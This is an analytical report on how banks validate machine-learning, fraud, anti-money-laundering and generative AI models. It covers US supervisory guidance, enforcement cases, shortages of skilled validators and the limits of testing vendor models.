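In a 2021 statement, US agencies said that each bank could decide how to classify its own monitoring systems, and that a simple tool that flags transactions above a certain value would probably not count as a model. But whatever a bank called its system, the agencies considered it prudent to test the thresholds periodically and have someone independent validate the method. They also said that validators of money-laundering models should have "sufficient expertise".

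The Federal Reserve withdrew that statement when it issued SR 26-2 in April 2026, and the OCC (2026) rescinded its own copy. Forvis Mazars' *Implications of the Updated Interagency MRM Guidance* (2026) notes the loss of guidance written specifically for money-laundering models. SR 26-2 still applies to machine learning models that score transactions, and it still calls in general terms for expertise. But it excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, an exclusion that probably covers many monitoring systems. The law still requires independent testing of banks' money-laundering controls, so the change affects how banks validate these systems more than whether anyone checks them.

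### Fraud models and a moving target

Better feedback makes fraud models easier to test, but the results go out of date faster. Fraudsters try different approaches until one works, whereas borrowers don't usually change their behaviour to defeat a credit model. In an opinion on money-laundering risks, the European Banking Authority (2025) warned that fraud and cybercrime were growing faster than the industry's defences, and that criminals were using AI to forge documents and get past identity checks. A model that would have caught 90% of last year's fraud may do much worse this year because criminals have abandoned the methods it catches.

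Criminals adapt to fraud models, which makes monitoring figures ambiguous. If a model blocked 1,000 frauds in March and 600 in April, criminals may have given up or found a way round it. Complaints will eventually show which happened, but only after customers have lost money. Before launch, a validator can ask the developers to remove all examples of one type of fraud from the training data and then test whether the model still catches it. This gives some idea of how well the model would detect a new method. To choose a realistic type, the validator needs to know what fraudsters have been doing lately.

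Banks respond to new methods by retraining their models often. If they retrain monthly, a validation that takes two months is out of date before it is finished. Money-laundering models can change quickly too. At the second French bank, retraining and launching a new version took two or three days, much less time than changing the settings of the old rule-based software. Dupont and colleagues suggest validating once how a model fits into the bank's procedures, and repeating the statistical tests as often as possible, ideally continuously.

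Validators would then spend much of their time checking the retraining process, including where the new data come from, which automatic tests each version must pass, and what happens if a version fails. These questions are as much about software engineering as statistics. In the 2021 statement, the US agencies allowed banks to make less important changes to money-laundering models without validating them again, but someone still had to decide which changes were important.

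Fraud models are also hard to validate because they have to work quickly. A card payment has to go through while the customer waits, so the model may have only a few milliseconds to score it. Investigators can't review the case first, and a false alarm immediately stops a genuine purchase. The time limit also creates a type of fault that is rare in credit models. Suppose one input is the number of payments on the card in the past minute. The developers calculate it from complete stored records, but in live use the counter may run a few seconds behind, so a thief who makes ten quick payments appears to have made only one or two. The model would do well in every test on stored data but miss the rapid payments it was built to catch. To find the fault, a validator would have to compare the stored inputs with those the live system used, and would need to know enough about payment systems to ask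 for them.

### Faults that lasted for years

Public enforcement cases show that faults in these systems can last a long time, but validators' lack of skill was not the main problem in the best-documented cases.

From at least 2009 until 2014, U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts its monitoring software produced, based on how many its roughly 30 investigators could handle rather than on how risky the transactions were. The bank also ran below-the-line tests, in which staff reviewed transactions that fell below the alert thresholds. In November 2011, staff found that on average half of the transactions tested over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* gives a range of 25% to 80% for the tests. These rates were high enough to show that the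 bank was missing suspicious activity, even without calculating an upper bound. The employees responsible asked for lower thresholds and more staff, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the testing instead.

The formal validation was no better. In 2008 the OCC told the bank that it had not validated the software properly. In 2010 it told the bank that the person who had since validated the software was not independent, because he also worked on the system. After that, the system's manager wrote the validations himself and had a colleague sign them. The colleague only read them and confirmed that they made sense to him. According to FinCEN, the manager told him that a proper review would cost tens of thousands of dollars and that he was sufficient "until we are forced to go there".

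The colleague may well have been unable to assess the software, but the bank had chosen him only to sign off on it. Its staff had already found and understood the fault. Two subordinates had warned a senior official, LaFontaine, about the limits, and FinCEN later penalised him. The bank lacked capacity, and the people who understood the problem lacked the authority to fix it. When the bank eventually reviewed some of the transactions it had missed, it filed 2,121 late reports covering more than $700 million.

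The British case concerns sanctions screening. In September 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Starling Bank, an online bank with about 3.6 million customers, nearly £29 million, partly for opening accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) also describes a mistake in the settings of Starling's screening software. From July 2017 to January 2023, the software checked individual customers against only 39 of the 3,088 names on the UK sanctions list, those of people with British citizenship or residence. At least one person on the full list opened an account.

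Anyone could have found this fault by entering the name of a listed person with no British connection and seeing that no alert appeared. But Starling had no formal method for testing the software and no record that anyone had ever tested it. The bank did not track the number of alerts either, so nobody noticed that the software produced none for individual customers in the seven months to January 2023. When the bank corrected the settings and screened its customers again, it got about 48,000 alerts to review. The FCA had already written to Starling in March 2021, noting that the bank was screening customers only against people known to have links to the UK and questioning why it accepted the risk.

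Starling's own review found that the people responsible for governance had a "capability gap" in their understanding of sanctions requirements. The bank's compliance and risk staff did not review the screening until early 2023, and its auditors did not review it until later that year. So there was no validator whose competence could be judged, and the fault had nothing to do with machine learning.

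Cases like these may be misleading, because regulators can most easily prove failures that leave a paper trail, such as ignored warnings or tests that nobody ran. If a validator who seemed skilled had approved a model that missed most laundering through invoices, the bank might still not know.

Broader supervisory evidence points to a lack of expertise. The European Banking Authority collects reports of serious weaknesses in financial firms' money-laundering controls. In more than half of them, improper use of compliance technology appeared to be at least partly to blame. The Authority named inadequate in-house expertise, poor governance and insufficient oversight as obstacles to using such technology well. It also warned about off-the-shelf products that did not suit the firms that bought them. However, the reports cover payment companies and other firms as well as banks, and the Authority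 does not say in how many cases a validator had checked the technology.

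## How short are banks of validators with machine learning skills?

Most banks report that they have too few model risk staff, but nobody appears to have tested how many of their existing validators could find a serious fault in a boosted-tree model. A validator of such models needs to know something about statistics, machine learning, software, the bank's products and the law.

### Five subjects, two common backgrounds

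Many validators learned their trade on credit scorecards or on models that price derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or an interest rate. The ratings below are generalisations about typical careers.

| Subject | A question that depends on it | Validator from scorecards | Validator from derivatives pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Could a 2% default rate among 200 borrowers be chance? | Strong | Strong, with less practice on customer data |
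| Machine learning | How many settings did the developers try, and on which data? | Weak | Weak |
| Software | Do the live inputs match the stored ones? | Varies | Strong |
| Products | When does the collections desk make its calls? | Strong on loans, weak on fraud and laundering | Weak on loans and payments |
| Law | Do the reasons in a refusal letter match what the model scored? | Good | Weak on consumer law |

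Someone who has validated scorecards for ten years knows how the bank records a default, why rejected applicants matter, and how a model can rank borrowers well while predicting the wrong default rate. This knowledge is just as useful for boosted trees. But this validator could read a scorecard's coefficients directly, and so has had little reason to ask about tree depth, learning rates or whether developers encoded the data before or after splitting it. They may also have worked in an older statistical package and be slow to read the developers' Python code.

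Derivatives validators often check a model by rederiving its equations, writing their own version of the code and comparing the results with market prices. They can usually program well and follow the mathematics of a neural network. However, a pricing model starts from a theory and has a modest number of parameters, which the bank sets to match current prices, while a credit model starts from records of past customers. A derivatives validator may never have had to ask who is missing from a dataset, or whether somebody overwrote a field after the outcome was known.

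Universities teach statistics and machine learning, but people mostly learn about lending, payments and compliance by working in a bank for years. Arpit Jain, who validates credit models at NatWest, says in CeFPro's *How Model Risk Management Is Evolving in the Age of AI* (2026) that strong mathematicians are fairly easy to recruit. But Jain finds that many candidates who are good at machine learning struggle to apply it to credit risk or financial crime in a way that would satisfy a regulator. People with long experience of banking can explain a model's limitations to a committee, but often lack the technical depth to back up their challenge. Jain thinks it takes years of exposure to develop both skills, and that a bank cannot easily speed this up. This is one validator's opinion, but it matches what the French banking supervisor's researchers saw at a bank that was trying to build teams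 with both kinds of experience.

A bank can spread the five subjects across a team, but the members still need to know enough of each other's subjects to recognize when to raise a problem with each other. Suppose a machine learning specialist sees the number of collections calls near the top of the loan model's SHAP ranking. A colleague knows that the collections desk calls only people who have already fallen behind. The specialist won't think to ask about this without first suspecting a problem with timing, and the colleague, who never sees the ranking, has no reason to mention it.

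### Staffing figures from 2024 to 2026

The longest-running survey comes from ProSight, the financial industry association that succeeded the Risk Management Association (RMA). ProSight (2026) asked what stood in the way of expanding validation, and respondents could give more than one answer. Cost came first at 69%, followed by talent and resources at 55% each and technology at 18%. Banks of every size said they had fewer people than they would ideally have. Most also wanted more support staff, who work in model risk but do not carry out validations. ProSight's summary does not give the number of respondents.

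In an earlier round, RMA (2024) surveyed 100 senior risk leaders, mostly in North America. Banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 people validating models and wanted 18 more, which left them about 14% below their ideal. This is a moderate shortage, but it measures only headcount, and RMA noted that even fully staffed teams had gaps in their knowledge.

RMA mentioned strong demand for quantitative skills in general and for people who model assets and liabilities, a long-established field that covers how interest rates affect a bank's balance sheet. The staff that banks found hard to hire may therefore not have been machine learning specialists, and a bank could fill all 18 posts with people from these other groups without getting better at reviewing boosted trees.

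In Deloitte's 2025 survey of 87 banks, three-quarters said that less than 5% of their validation staff worked on AI models. This is partly because a third of the banks did not use AI or machine learning models at all. But even if all of those banks are among the three-quarters, more than 60% of the banks that do use such models had less than 5% of their validation staff working on them.

Whether that is too little depends on how many AI models each bank has, which Deloitte does not report. If 3% of a bank's models use machine learning, 5% of its validators may be a fair share. Team size also matters. In a team of 100, 5% is five people, who can specialise and check each other's work. In a team of ten, it is half the time of one person, who will probably review too few machine learning models to become good at it.

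Demand for validation is rising. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, which reports the consultancy's latest survey of banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, found that the number of validations had grown by more than 10% in a year. About 80% of the banks expected more models to need validating in the following year. A quarter had set up dedicated teams to validate generative AI and AI agents. McKinsey's figures do not show whether those teams add to the total number of skilled people or take the best machine learning validators away from credit and fraud models.

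Staff numbers do not seem to be growing with the workload. *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), a study of 44 banks by the trade publication Risk.net, found that model risk managers had to "do more with less" and were taking on more AI work with flat resources. Another article in the series, *From gatekeeper to coach*, refers to "resource cuts". Both could be true if some banks have cut their teams while the typical bank has not. If the number of validations grows by 10% a year and staffing stays the same, the time available for each one falls by 9% in the first year and by a quarter after three, though faster ways of working could make up for this.

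Some of the pressure comes from how banks use their existing staff. In *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, from the same Risk.net study, banks complained of spending scarce resources on models of limited importance. SR 26-2 gives US banks more freedom to drop such reviews. This could free up a good deal of time, but only for validators who had been reviewing simple models.

### Has the shortage eased since 2021?

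RMA's first survey dates from about 2021, when machine learning was already common in banks but few had much experience validating it. American Banker's *Talent gap poses challenge as banks seek to validate their models* reported the results from 62 banks. ProSight's latest round covers the same four barriers.

| Barrier to expanding validation | About 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 72% | 56% | 55% |
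| Cost | 63% | 69% | 69% |
| Resources | 37% | not reported | 55% |
| Technology | 9% | 19% | 18% |

Talent has gone from the most common complaint to the second most common. The share of banks citing it fell from 72% to 56%, a drop only just too large to put down to chance. If the 62 and 100 banks had been drawn at random, the true fall could have been anywhere between 1 and 31 percentage points. But banks chose whether to take part, so the uncertainty is larger. The figure has hardly changed since 2024.

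The categories also overlap. If a bank cannot find a machine learning validator for $150,000 a year but might find one for $250,000, its head of model risk could reasonably describe the problem as talent, cost or resources. The rise in "resources" from 37% to 55% may therefore reflect the same shortage of talent. The question is also about obstacles to expansion, so a bank that is content with a weak team would have no obstacle to report.

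ProSight's *Model Risk*, a note on the first round of the survey, reports that most banks already had their ideal number of validators or were within one or two hires of it. Yet talent was the most common complaint, which suggests that respondents did not mean headcount. Many banks may have had enough people but not the right ones. Or most banks may have been small, so that one or two vacancies were a large part of the team and hard to fill. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

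The second round, RMA's *The Risk Management Association Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023), covered 53 firms in late 2022. It found about as many validators as the year before, although 73% of the firms were by then using AI or machine learning. RMA consultant Thomas Gregory said at the time that answers to the repeated questions had mostly stayed the same, with a few signs of progress.

Evidence from Europe is similar. Among banks that use AI, 39% told Deloitte in 2025 that skills were a significant challenge, compared with 42% in 2023. The 2025 survey included just under 60 such banks, so a difference of three percentage points is about two banks. Over the same period, the share that named transparency and explainability fell from 75% to 55%. Banks apparently became more comfortable with their models but not much happier about their skills. Given the experiments on explanations, that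 growing comfort is only partly reassuring.

*Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, written about two years into the pandemic and apparently by a consultancy, reported that many European banks had too little knowledge of machine learning, or too few people with it, to manage either development or validation on their own. It recommended that a senior machine learning expert supervise the first rounds of validation, because training for validators was generally not enough. Developers and validators were both short of knowledge then, but banks have since hired many AI developers, so even a validation team that has learned a lot may be further behind the people whose work it reviews.

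### Competition for the same people

Bankers usually blame technology firms for the shortage, but the best count of where bank staff go only partly supports this. American Banker reported in 2021 that technology giants and digital finance companies were drawing qualified candidates away from banks, just as models were becoming more complex. Evident (2023), a company that tracks AI in banking through online job profiles and other public documents, found that most AI staff who left one of the 60 large banks and payment firms it followed went to another bank. Amazon was the largest employer of those who left the industry, though Evident had very little data on this. Technology firms may contribute more to the shortage earlier, by recruiting graduates who would otherwise have gone into banking.

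Evident also found that banks hired more of their AI staff from other banks than from any other source. If validators move in the same way, a bank can solve its own shortage by paying more, but this leaves another bank with a vacancy and the industry with no more validators than before.

Hedge funds also compete with banks for these staff. The recruitment firm Barclay Simpson (2026) surveyed employers and candidates in quantitative finance and described banks as struggling to keep their best people. Seven in ten employers said that candidates' pay expectations made hiring difficult, and 63% said that candidates lacked technical or regulatory knowledge. Some banks had made senior staff redundant to free up money to keep skilled juniors. If Jain is right about how long validators take to develop judgement, a validation team that did this would lose more than it gained.

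The guide mainly covers people who work with traders, so it is indirect evidence about validators. It mentions continued hiring in model validation, particularly of candidates who know derivatives. Employers also want machine learning skills, but generally alongside traditional quantitative ones. Together with RMA's remark about asset and liability modelling, this suggests that much of the demand for validators has little to do with machine learning.

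Validation teams also compete with developers at their own bank for people who understand machine learning, and development is often the more attractive job. In *Analyse this*, a Risk.net article on careers in quantitative finance, practitioners pointed out that taking a model apart can be an interesting challenge for a graduate, but is not the same as designing one. Developers can point to a product that makes money, while a validator's best work may be stopping the bank from launching a model.

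Developers outnumber validators at most banks. RMA's 2022 survey found a median of two developers for each validator, and the ratio ranged from 1 to 2.6 across bank sizes. In Deloitte's survey, 54% of large banks had more than 100 developers, while 84% had fewer than 100 validators. Some imbalance is reasonable because building a model takes longer than reviewing it, but it becomes a problem if developers learn new methods faster than validators do.

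Early figures show little sign that validators were falling behind data scientists in number. Evident found that in the five months to March 2023, the number of data scientists at 23 large banks grew by just over 6% and the number of model risk staff by about 5%. The period is short and Evident called the figures provisional. More recent counts are clear only for development staff. TechInformed's *JPMorgan, Wells Fargo, Citigroup lead AI hiring* (2025) reported from Evident's data that AI jobs in banking had grown by 13% in six months, while total bank employment had fallen by about 3% over two years.

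Evident's count of "responsible AI" specialists does not measure the shortage of validators with machine learning skills, because it covers people with jobs in AI governance, risk and ethics. Evident's 2023 report put model validators in a separate group with other model risk staff. HR Dive reported that 50 banks had just 247 "responsible AI" specialists between them at the end of 2024. American Banker's *Bankers say talent gap is in deploying, not building AI* gives a total of more than 112,000 people working on AI at the 50 banks Evident tracks, so the specialists would make up about 0.2%. That total includes the model risk group.

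### More models, and more things called models

The other cause is the growing number of models. In *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking*, a survey of 79 model risk leaders that Moody's ran with Risk.net in early 2026, every bank reported having more models than two years before. The number grew by more than 50% at 9% of retail banks and 17% of investment banks. Deloitte found that the average had risen sharply since 2023 at large banks, to 365 models, but had fallen slightly at small banks, to 58, and at medium-sized ones, to 132. The large-bank average excludes six banks with more than 1,000 models each. Different banks answered in 2023, so some of these changes may come from the sample.

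Some of this growth comes from models that were already in use. Deloitte suggests that inventories expand as banks get better at finding such models, and regulators have broadened what counts as a model. A spreadsheet used to price loans since 2012 may enter the inventory only in 2025. It still needs a first validation, which takes time a validator could have spent on a fraud model.

McKinsey's *Global risk productivity survey* found that banks were holding the staff and budgets of their risk departments steady while those departments took on responsibility for cyberattacks, climate change and outside suppliers. A head of model risk who asks for a machine learning specialist therefore has to compete with requests from these areas.

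### Small banks

In Deloitte's survey, about 93% of small banks (those with balance sheets below €30 billion) and 67% of medium-sized banks had no more than ten validators. At small banks, the same team usually runs the rest of model risk management, including policies, the model inventory and reports to senior managers.

A bank can have enough time to validate its models but lack the skills. A small bank with 58 models that follows the survey's average timetable would review about 39% of them every year and 35% every two or three years, which comes to roughly 30 reviews a year. Two validators would have about three weeks for each review, which is tight. Six would have about nine weeks, enough for a serious review of most models. But if none of the six has ever built a tree-based model, the extra weeks will not help them much with the one fraud model that uses several hundred trees.

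Such a bank may not be able to justify hiring a specialist for one or two models, and a specialist may not want a job with so little work. The bank can buy the skill from outside, but it still needs someone who can tell whether the outside work is any good, which American Banker's 2021 article identified as a choke point. The Independent Community Bankers of America, a trade group, was then asking regulators to let small banks share staff and common standards. Small banks also started later, and Gregory noted that they had come under regulatory pressure several years after the largest ones.

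Chris Nichols of SouthState, a regional US bank, told American Banker that big banks were more likely to find the talent they needed but had to carry out more rigorous validations, which cost more and took longer.

### Self-reported shortages and untested skills

Nearly all of this evidence comes from banks describing themselves. The head of a validation team has good reason to say that it needs more staff, since the survey may help at the next budget meeting, but little reason to say that the existing staff cannot do their jobs. The surveys therefore probably overstate the shortage of people and understate the shortage of skill.

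Bankers can be generous when they assess their own AI knowledge. American Banker's *Bankers say they're AI fluent, but measurement is 'ad hoc'* (2026) reported on a survey of 206 banking professionals, in which 16% rated their organisation's AI literacy as high or very high and 24% gave their own department that rating. Most of their banks had no way of measuring AI literacy. The respondents were not specifically validators, but there is no obvious reason why validators would be less generous to themselves.

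Most of the sponsors also gain from a shortage. Deloitte and McKinsey advise banks on model risk, Moody's sells software for managing model inventories, Barclay Simpson earns fees from recruitment, and ProSight runs its survey through its own Model Validation Consortium. This interest does not make their figures false, and several of them published results that do little for their business, such as the stable inventories at small banks. But it makes their counts of staff and models more reliable than their descriptions of how urgent the problem is.

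The largest weakness in this evidence is that "talent" can refer to either the number of validators or their skills. A bank with too few validators and a bank whose validators all trained on scorecards would give the same answer. RMA wrote in 2024 that some banks were "understaffed or under-skilled", but did not say how many had each problem. Deloitte's question about expertise in financial crime, to which only 40% of banks answered yes, is more specific, but the answers still depend on how each bank defines expertise.

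No published study appears to measure validators' skill directly. The nearest substitute is the planted-fault exercise at ING, but its participants were not a validation team at work. Banks already hold some of the evidence needed to measure it. For each machine learning model that failed after approval, a bank could use the validation file to ask whether the fault was visible in the validator's material, whether the validator had time to look, and whether anyone on the team would have recognised it.

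## Which AI systems escape full validation?

Even a skilled validator can do little with a model they cannot examine properly. Vendors often withhold the code and training data of the models they sell, so validators can test these models only from the outside. Many banks also keep a separate list for generative AI, which produces text and other content, and for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Systems on that list may never reach a validator. About half of the banks in Deloitte's survey leave financial-crime models out of model risk management, so many of those models may never reach a validator either.

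### Testing a vendor's model from the outside

Suppose a bank buys a model that estimates the probability that a credit card applicant will default within a year. The bank sends the vendor twenty facts about each applicant. The vendor adds information from its own records, and its software returns a probability. The bank never sees the model's formula, its code or the loan data the vendor used to develop it.

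The validator can still back-test the model on the bank's own customers by asking the vendor to score people who applied two years ago. A model may perform well across all the vendor's clients but poorly at a bank that lends mainly to farmers or students.

Some vendors pool data from their clients, so the bank's past borrowers may have been in the training data, and testing the model on them would then overstate its accuracy. A validator who suspects this can ask when the training data end and test only on later applicants. Small banks may also have too few defaults to judge the model's accuracy reliably. If the model predicts 50 defaults among 2,000 cardholders and only 40 occur, the model may be too pessimistic, but even a model with correct probabilities would miss by at least 10 about one time in six.

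The validator can also take a real applicant and change one input at a time. With five values for each of twenty inputs, this takes 100 queries. Testing every pair of inputs takes 4,750, and testing every combination would take about 95 trillion. At a million queries a second, that would take about three years, so the validator has to choose combinations that are likely to matter to borrowers.

| Test | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
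|---|---|---|
| Compare past predictions with the bank's own outcomes | Poor ranking, wrong default rates, weak segments | How the model would treat people the bank turned down |
| Change one or two inputs | Effects in the wrong direction, sudden jumps, some interactions | The effect of information the vendor adds |
| Compare with the bank's own challenger model | Applicants on whom the two disagree | Why they disagree |
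| Resend the same applicants every month | A change the vendor did not announce | What the vendor changed |

The information the vendor adds is the hardest part to test. Suppose it includes the number of calls from debt collectors, the same kind of leak as in the earlier loan model. The validator cannot see or change that number. If the vendor scores past applicants using today's records, the leak will make the results look excellent. The validator could expose the leak by saving the model's predictions for new applicants and comparing them with what happened a year later, but by then the bank may have issued thousands of cards.

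Testing a vendor's model from the outside cannot show which borrowers the vendor left out of its data, how it defined a default or how many settings it tried. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve, OCC and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation accept that banks may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. They still call it sound practice to understand a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design and development data, which a bank can do only if the vendor cooperates.

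### What banks do when a vendor won't explain

Vendors rarely cooperate enough with validators. In ProSight's 2026 survey, 2% of respondents said that vendors describe the black-box components of their models very well or extremely well, compared with 1% and 3% in the two previous years. Sixty-one percent said that vendors fell short in explaining theory and conceptual soundness, and 63% said the same about design and analytics.

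These are customers' opinions, and some validators may have failed to understand an adequate description of a machine learning model, but that is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result. On a less subjective question, almost half of respondents (48%) said that no more than a tenth of their vendors provide evidence that an independent party has validated their models.

Banks respond to a vendor's poor documentation or testing mostly with internal measures. They record a validation finding (54%), reconsider the model's risk rating (49%) or monitor it more often (44%). Only 14% said they stop using the vendor, and they probably meant that they would be willing to, because 96% had not ended any vendor relationship over such faults in three years.

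A validator's finding is a weak tool when the model comes from a vendor. It goes to a manager at the bank who cannot change the model and may have no contractual right to demand a change, whereas the developers of an in-house model can fix it themselves. ProSight reports that contracts often lack terms on what the vendor must provide for model risk management. Will Kutteh, who directs its Model Validation Consortium, describes banks as "beholden to their providers" because building their own models can cost too much. About nine in ten institutions outsource at least some of the building, running or checking of their models.

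### Would more skill help?

More skilled validators would help with everything except the vendor's refusal. It takes skill to suspect that the bank's own customers were in the training data, or to choose which of the trillions of input combinations to try. Skilled validators also ask better questions. A vendor can answer "Please describe your methodology" with a brochure. It would find it harder to avoid "For each input, was the value recorded before or after the lending decision?", which it can answer without revealing a trade secret. When documentation is deficient, 84% of institutions ask the vendor for more, and another 10% accept its claim that the analytics are valid.

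A validator's skill is most valuable before the bank signs the contract, while the vendor can still lose the sale. Model risk staff take part in bringing in new vendors at 76% of institutions, so most banks have a chance to insist on test data, notice of changes and an independent validation report. A validator who arrives after the purchase can recommend limits on the model's use. But if the vendor won't reveal its training data, a more skilled validator can only describe more precisely what the bank does not know.

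Regulators may be able to put more pressure on vendors than a single bank can. In September 2026 US regulators proposed closer supervision of core providers, the companies that run many smaller banks' account and payment systems. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the regulators complained that these firms sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence.

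On the same day, they proposed new guidance on managing vendors in general. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) that banks would remain liable for what vendors do on their behalf. The proposal is open for comment until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). It is non-binding and addressed to banks and credit unions, so it would not by itself force a vendor to disclose anything.

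### Why the usual tests fit generative AI badly

Generative AI often comes from an outside supplier too, so validators face the same secrecy. But the usual tests would not suit it even if validators had full access to the code. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read the transactions behind each money-laundering alert and draft a one-page summary for the investigator.

A credit model outputs one number, which can only be too high or too low, but a summary can be wrong in many more ways. It might include a payment that never happened, confuse two people with the same surname or leave out the one transfer that matters. It might also get every fact right and still make the customer sound harmless. The validator has to decide which of these count as errors before measuring how often they occur.

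An alert summary also has no single correct version. A validator can compare a predicted default with what the borrower did, but two good investigators would write different summaries of the same alert, and both could be acceptable. Software can check the parts that have right answers, such as whether every amount in the summary appears in the bank's records, but whether the summary stresses the right things is a matter of judgement. The bank can ask experienced investigators to grade a sample, though they will sometimes disagree. It can also have a second language model grade the summaries, but then the validator needs to test that model against human graders as well.

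A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can also produce a different summary of the same alert each time. If it omits a crucial payment from 5% of its summaries of one alert, a validator who tests it once will probably miss the problem. By the same calculation as in below-the-line testing, the validator needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the omission at least once. For a test set of 200 alerts, that would mean 11,800 summaries. The bank can reduce the randomness, but the model may then repeat the same mistake every time.

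Finally, a supplier may update its language model on its own schedule, whereas a bank's boosted-tree model stays the same until the bank refits it. A validation report from March may therefore describe a model that the bank no longer uses in June. Banks can often stay on a fixed version until the supplier withdraws it. To manage these changes, banks can keep a standard set of test alerts and rerun it after every change, including changes to their own instructions to the model.

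With agents, errors also build up from step to step. If a task takes ten steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task correctly about 90% of the time. An agent may also take wrong actions, such as freezing the wrong account, so the validator needs a safe copy of the bank's systems to test it in.

Validators can therefore test generative AI, but much of the work is designing test cases, sampling outputs and judging written answers. A validator with ten years' experience on scorecards will know how to calculate the sample size but may never have had to decide what counts as a good answer.

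### Outside the US guidance since April 2026

In a footnote to SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, such as boosted-tree loan models and neural networks that score card payments. The agencies leave each bank to decide on suitable controls for the excluded systems through its own risk management.

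The agencies do not define generative or agentic AI, which makes the guidance hard to apply in some cases. For example, a bank might use a language model to estimate an applicant's income from bank statements, then use that estimate in a boosted-tree model that predicts default. The guidance covers the boosted-tree model, but it is unclear whether it also covers the income estimate, even though an error in the estimate could change the lending decision.

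Since SR 26-2 is not enforceable, the exclusion removes a description of good practice rather than a legal duty. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks must still confront the risks even if the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance. An opinion article in American Banker predicts that examiners will ask banks how they monitor, test and challenge these systems, and criticises the agencies for not saying what should replace the old expectations.

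In its April bulletin, the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to start filling the gap by issuing a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request was still only planned in May, according to the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The OCC's list of its 2026 bulletins, which runs to 2 December, does not include it. Even if issued, the request would only collect opinions, so new guidance is probably some way off.

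### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners to use when reviewing banks' use of AI. The title follows an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence", and does not refer to machines that surpass humans. In principle, the term covers even a simple fraud model, but the OCC states that the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems because SR 26-2's principles already apply to other AI systems.

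The framework has sixteen components in six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, whatever the technology. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent with permission to make payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Uses with more serious consequences may warrant less autonomy, more direct human oversight and "more independent validation".

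The OCC suggests that the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Some principles for validating ordinary models may be useful, and banks may adapt them to systems that give varying answers, change quickly or depend on a supplier's updates. These traits are most of the reasons the usual tests fit badly.

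The OCC groups independent challenge with internal audit under assurance. This could mislead a bank, because auditors do not normally test models themselves. A bank that relied on auditors to challenge its language models might confirm that somebody had approved each one without learning how often it was wrong.

Almost every suggestion in the framework uses "may" or "could", and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework's influence will depend on the questions examiners ask. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, writes that the OCC and the Federal Reserve already ask about AI in every routine examination, mainly to find out what banks are doing.

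### Separate inventories and missing tests

Many banks had moved AI out of the model inventory before the agencies excluded any of it. In ProSight's 2026 survey, conducted before April, 59% of respondents said their institutions recorded AI systems separately, up from 14% a year earlier. The share that gave responsibility for AI policy to a separate committee or working group rose from 4% to 28%.

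Whether anyone validates a system depends heavily on what the bank calls it. Each figure in the second column is 100% minus either the share of respondents who answered "never" or the share who gave any other answer.

| How the bank classifies the AI system | Validates at least sometimes | Never validates |
|---|---|---|
| As a model | 87% | 13% |
| In a separate AI inventory | 58% | 42% |
| As a tool that is not a model | 40% | 60% |

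ProSight does not say whether the 42% includes institutions without a separate inventory, which might also have answered "never". The survey also does not show what banks put in these inventories. Of the institutions surveyed, 75% used generative AI and 71% used machine learning. If some banks list all their AI together, boosted-tree models that SR 26-2 still covers may also be going without validation.

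In the survey's earlier 2024 round, 44% of banks consistently validated their AI and machine learning models, according to ProSight's *Emerging Risks, Lagging Models*, and some were still debating whether to treat such tools as models at all. The two rounds cannot show whether validation has become more or less common, because "consistently" is a higher standard than "at least sometimes" and the 2024 question did not separate systems by inventory. They do suggest that banks were validating AI inconsistently before the separate inventories existed.

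In 2026, 71% of institutions had people review the AI's output for mistakes, by far the most common control. Only 22% tested whether outputs were reasonable, 10% measured how often the AI made things up, and 6% tested for bias or unfairness. When the OCC prepared a framework with AI's help, it too had a person edit and approve the result.

Human review works best when the reviewer can see the mistake. Suppose the alert-summary model produces 10,000 summaries a year and leaves out something important in 2% of them. An investigator who checks the transactions can find most of the 200 omissions, but then the summary saves little time. An investigator who reads only the summary will find almost none, because it doesn't show what was left out. Reviewers also correct summaries one at a time, so unless the bank records and analyses the corrections, it will not learn of repeated errors, such as the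 model making the same mistake with every customer who has accounts in two currencies.

Some regulators also have doubts about this control. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

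### Sensible tailoring or removal from challenge?

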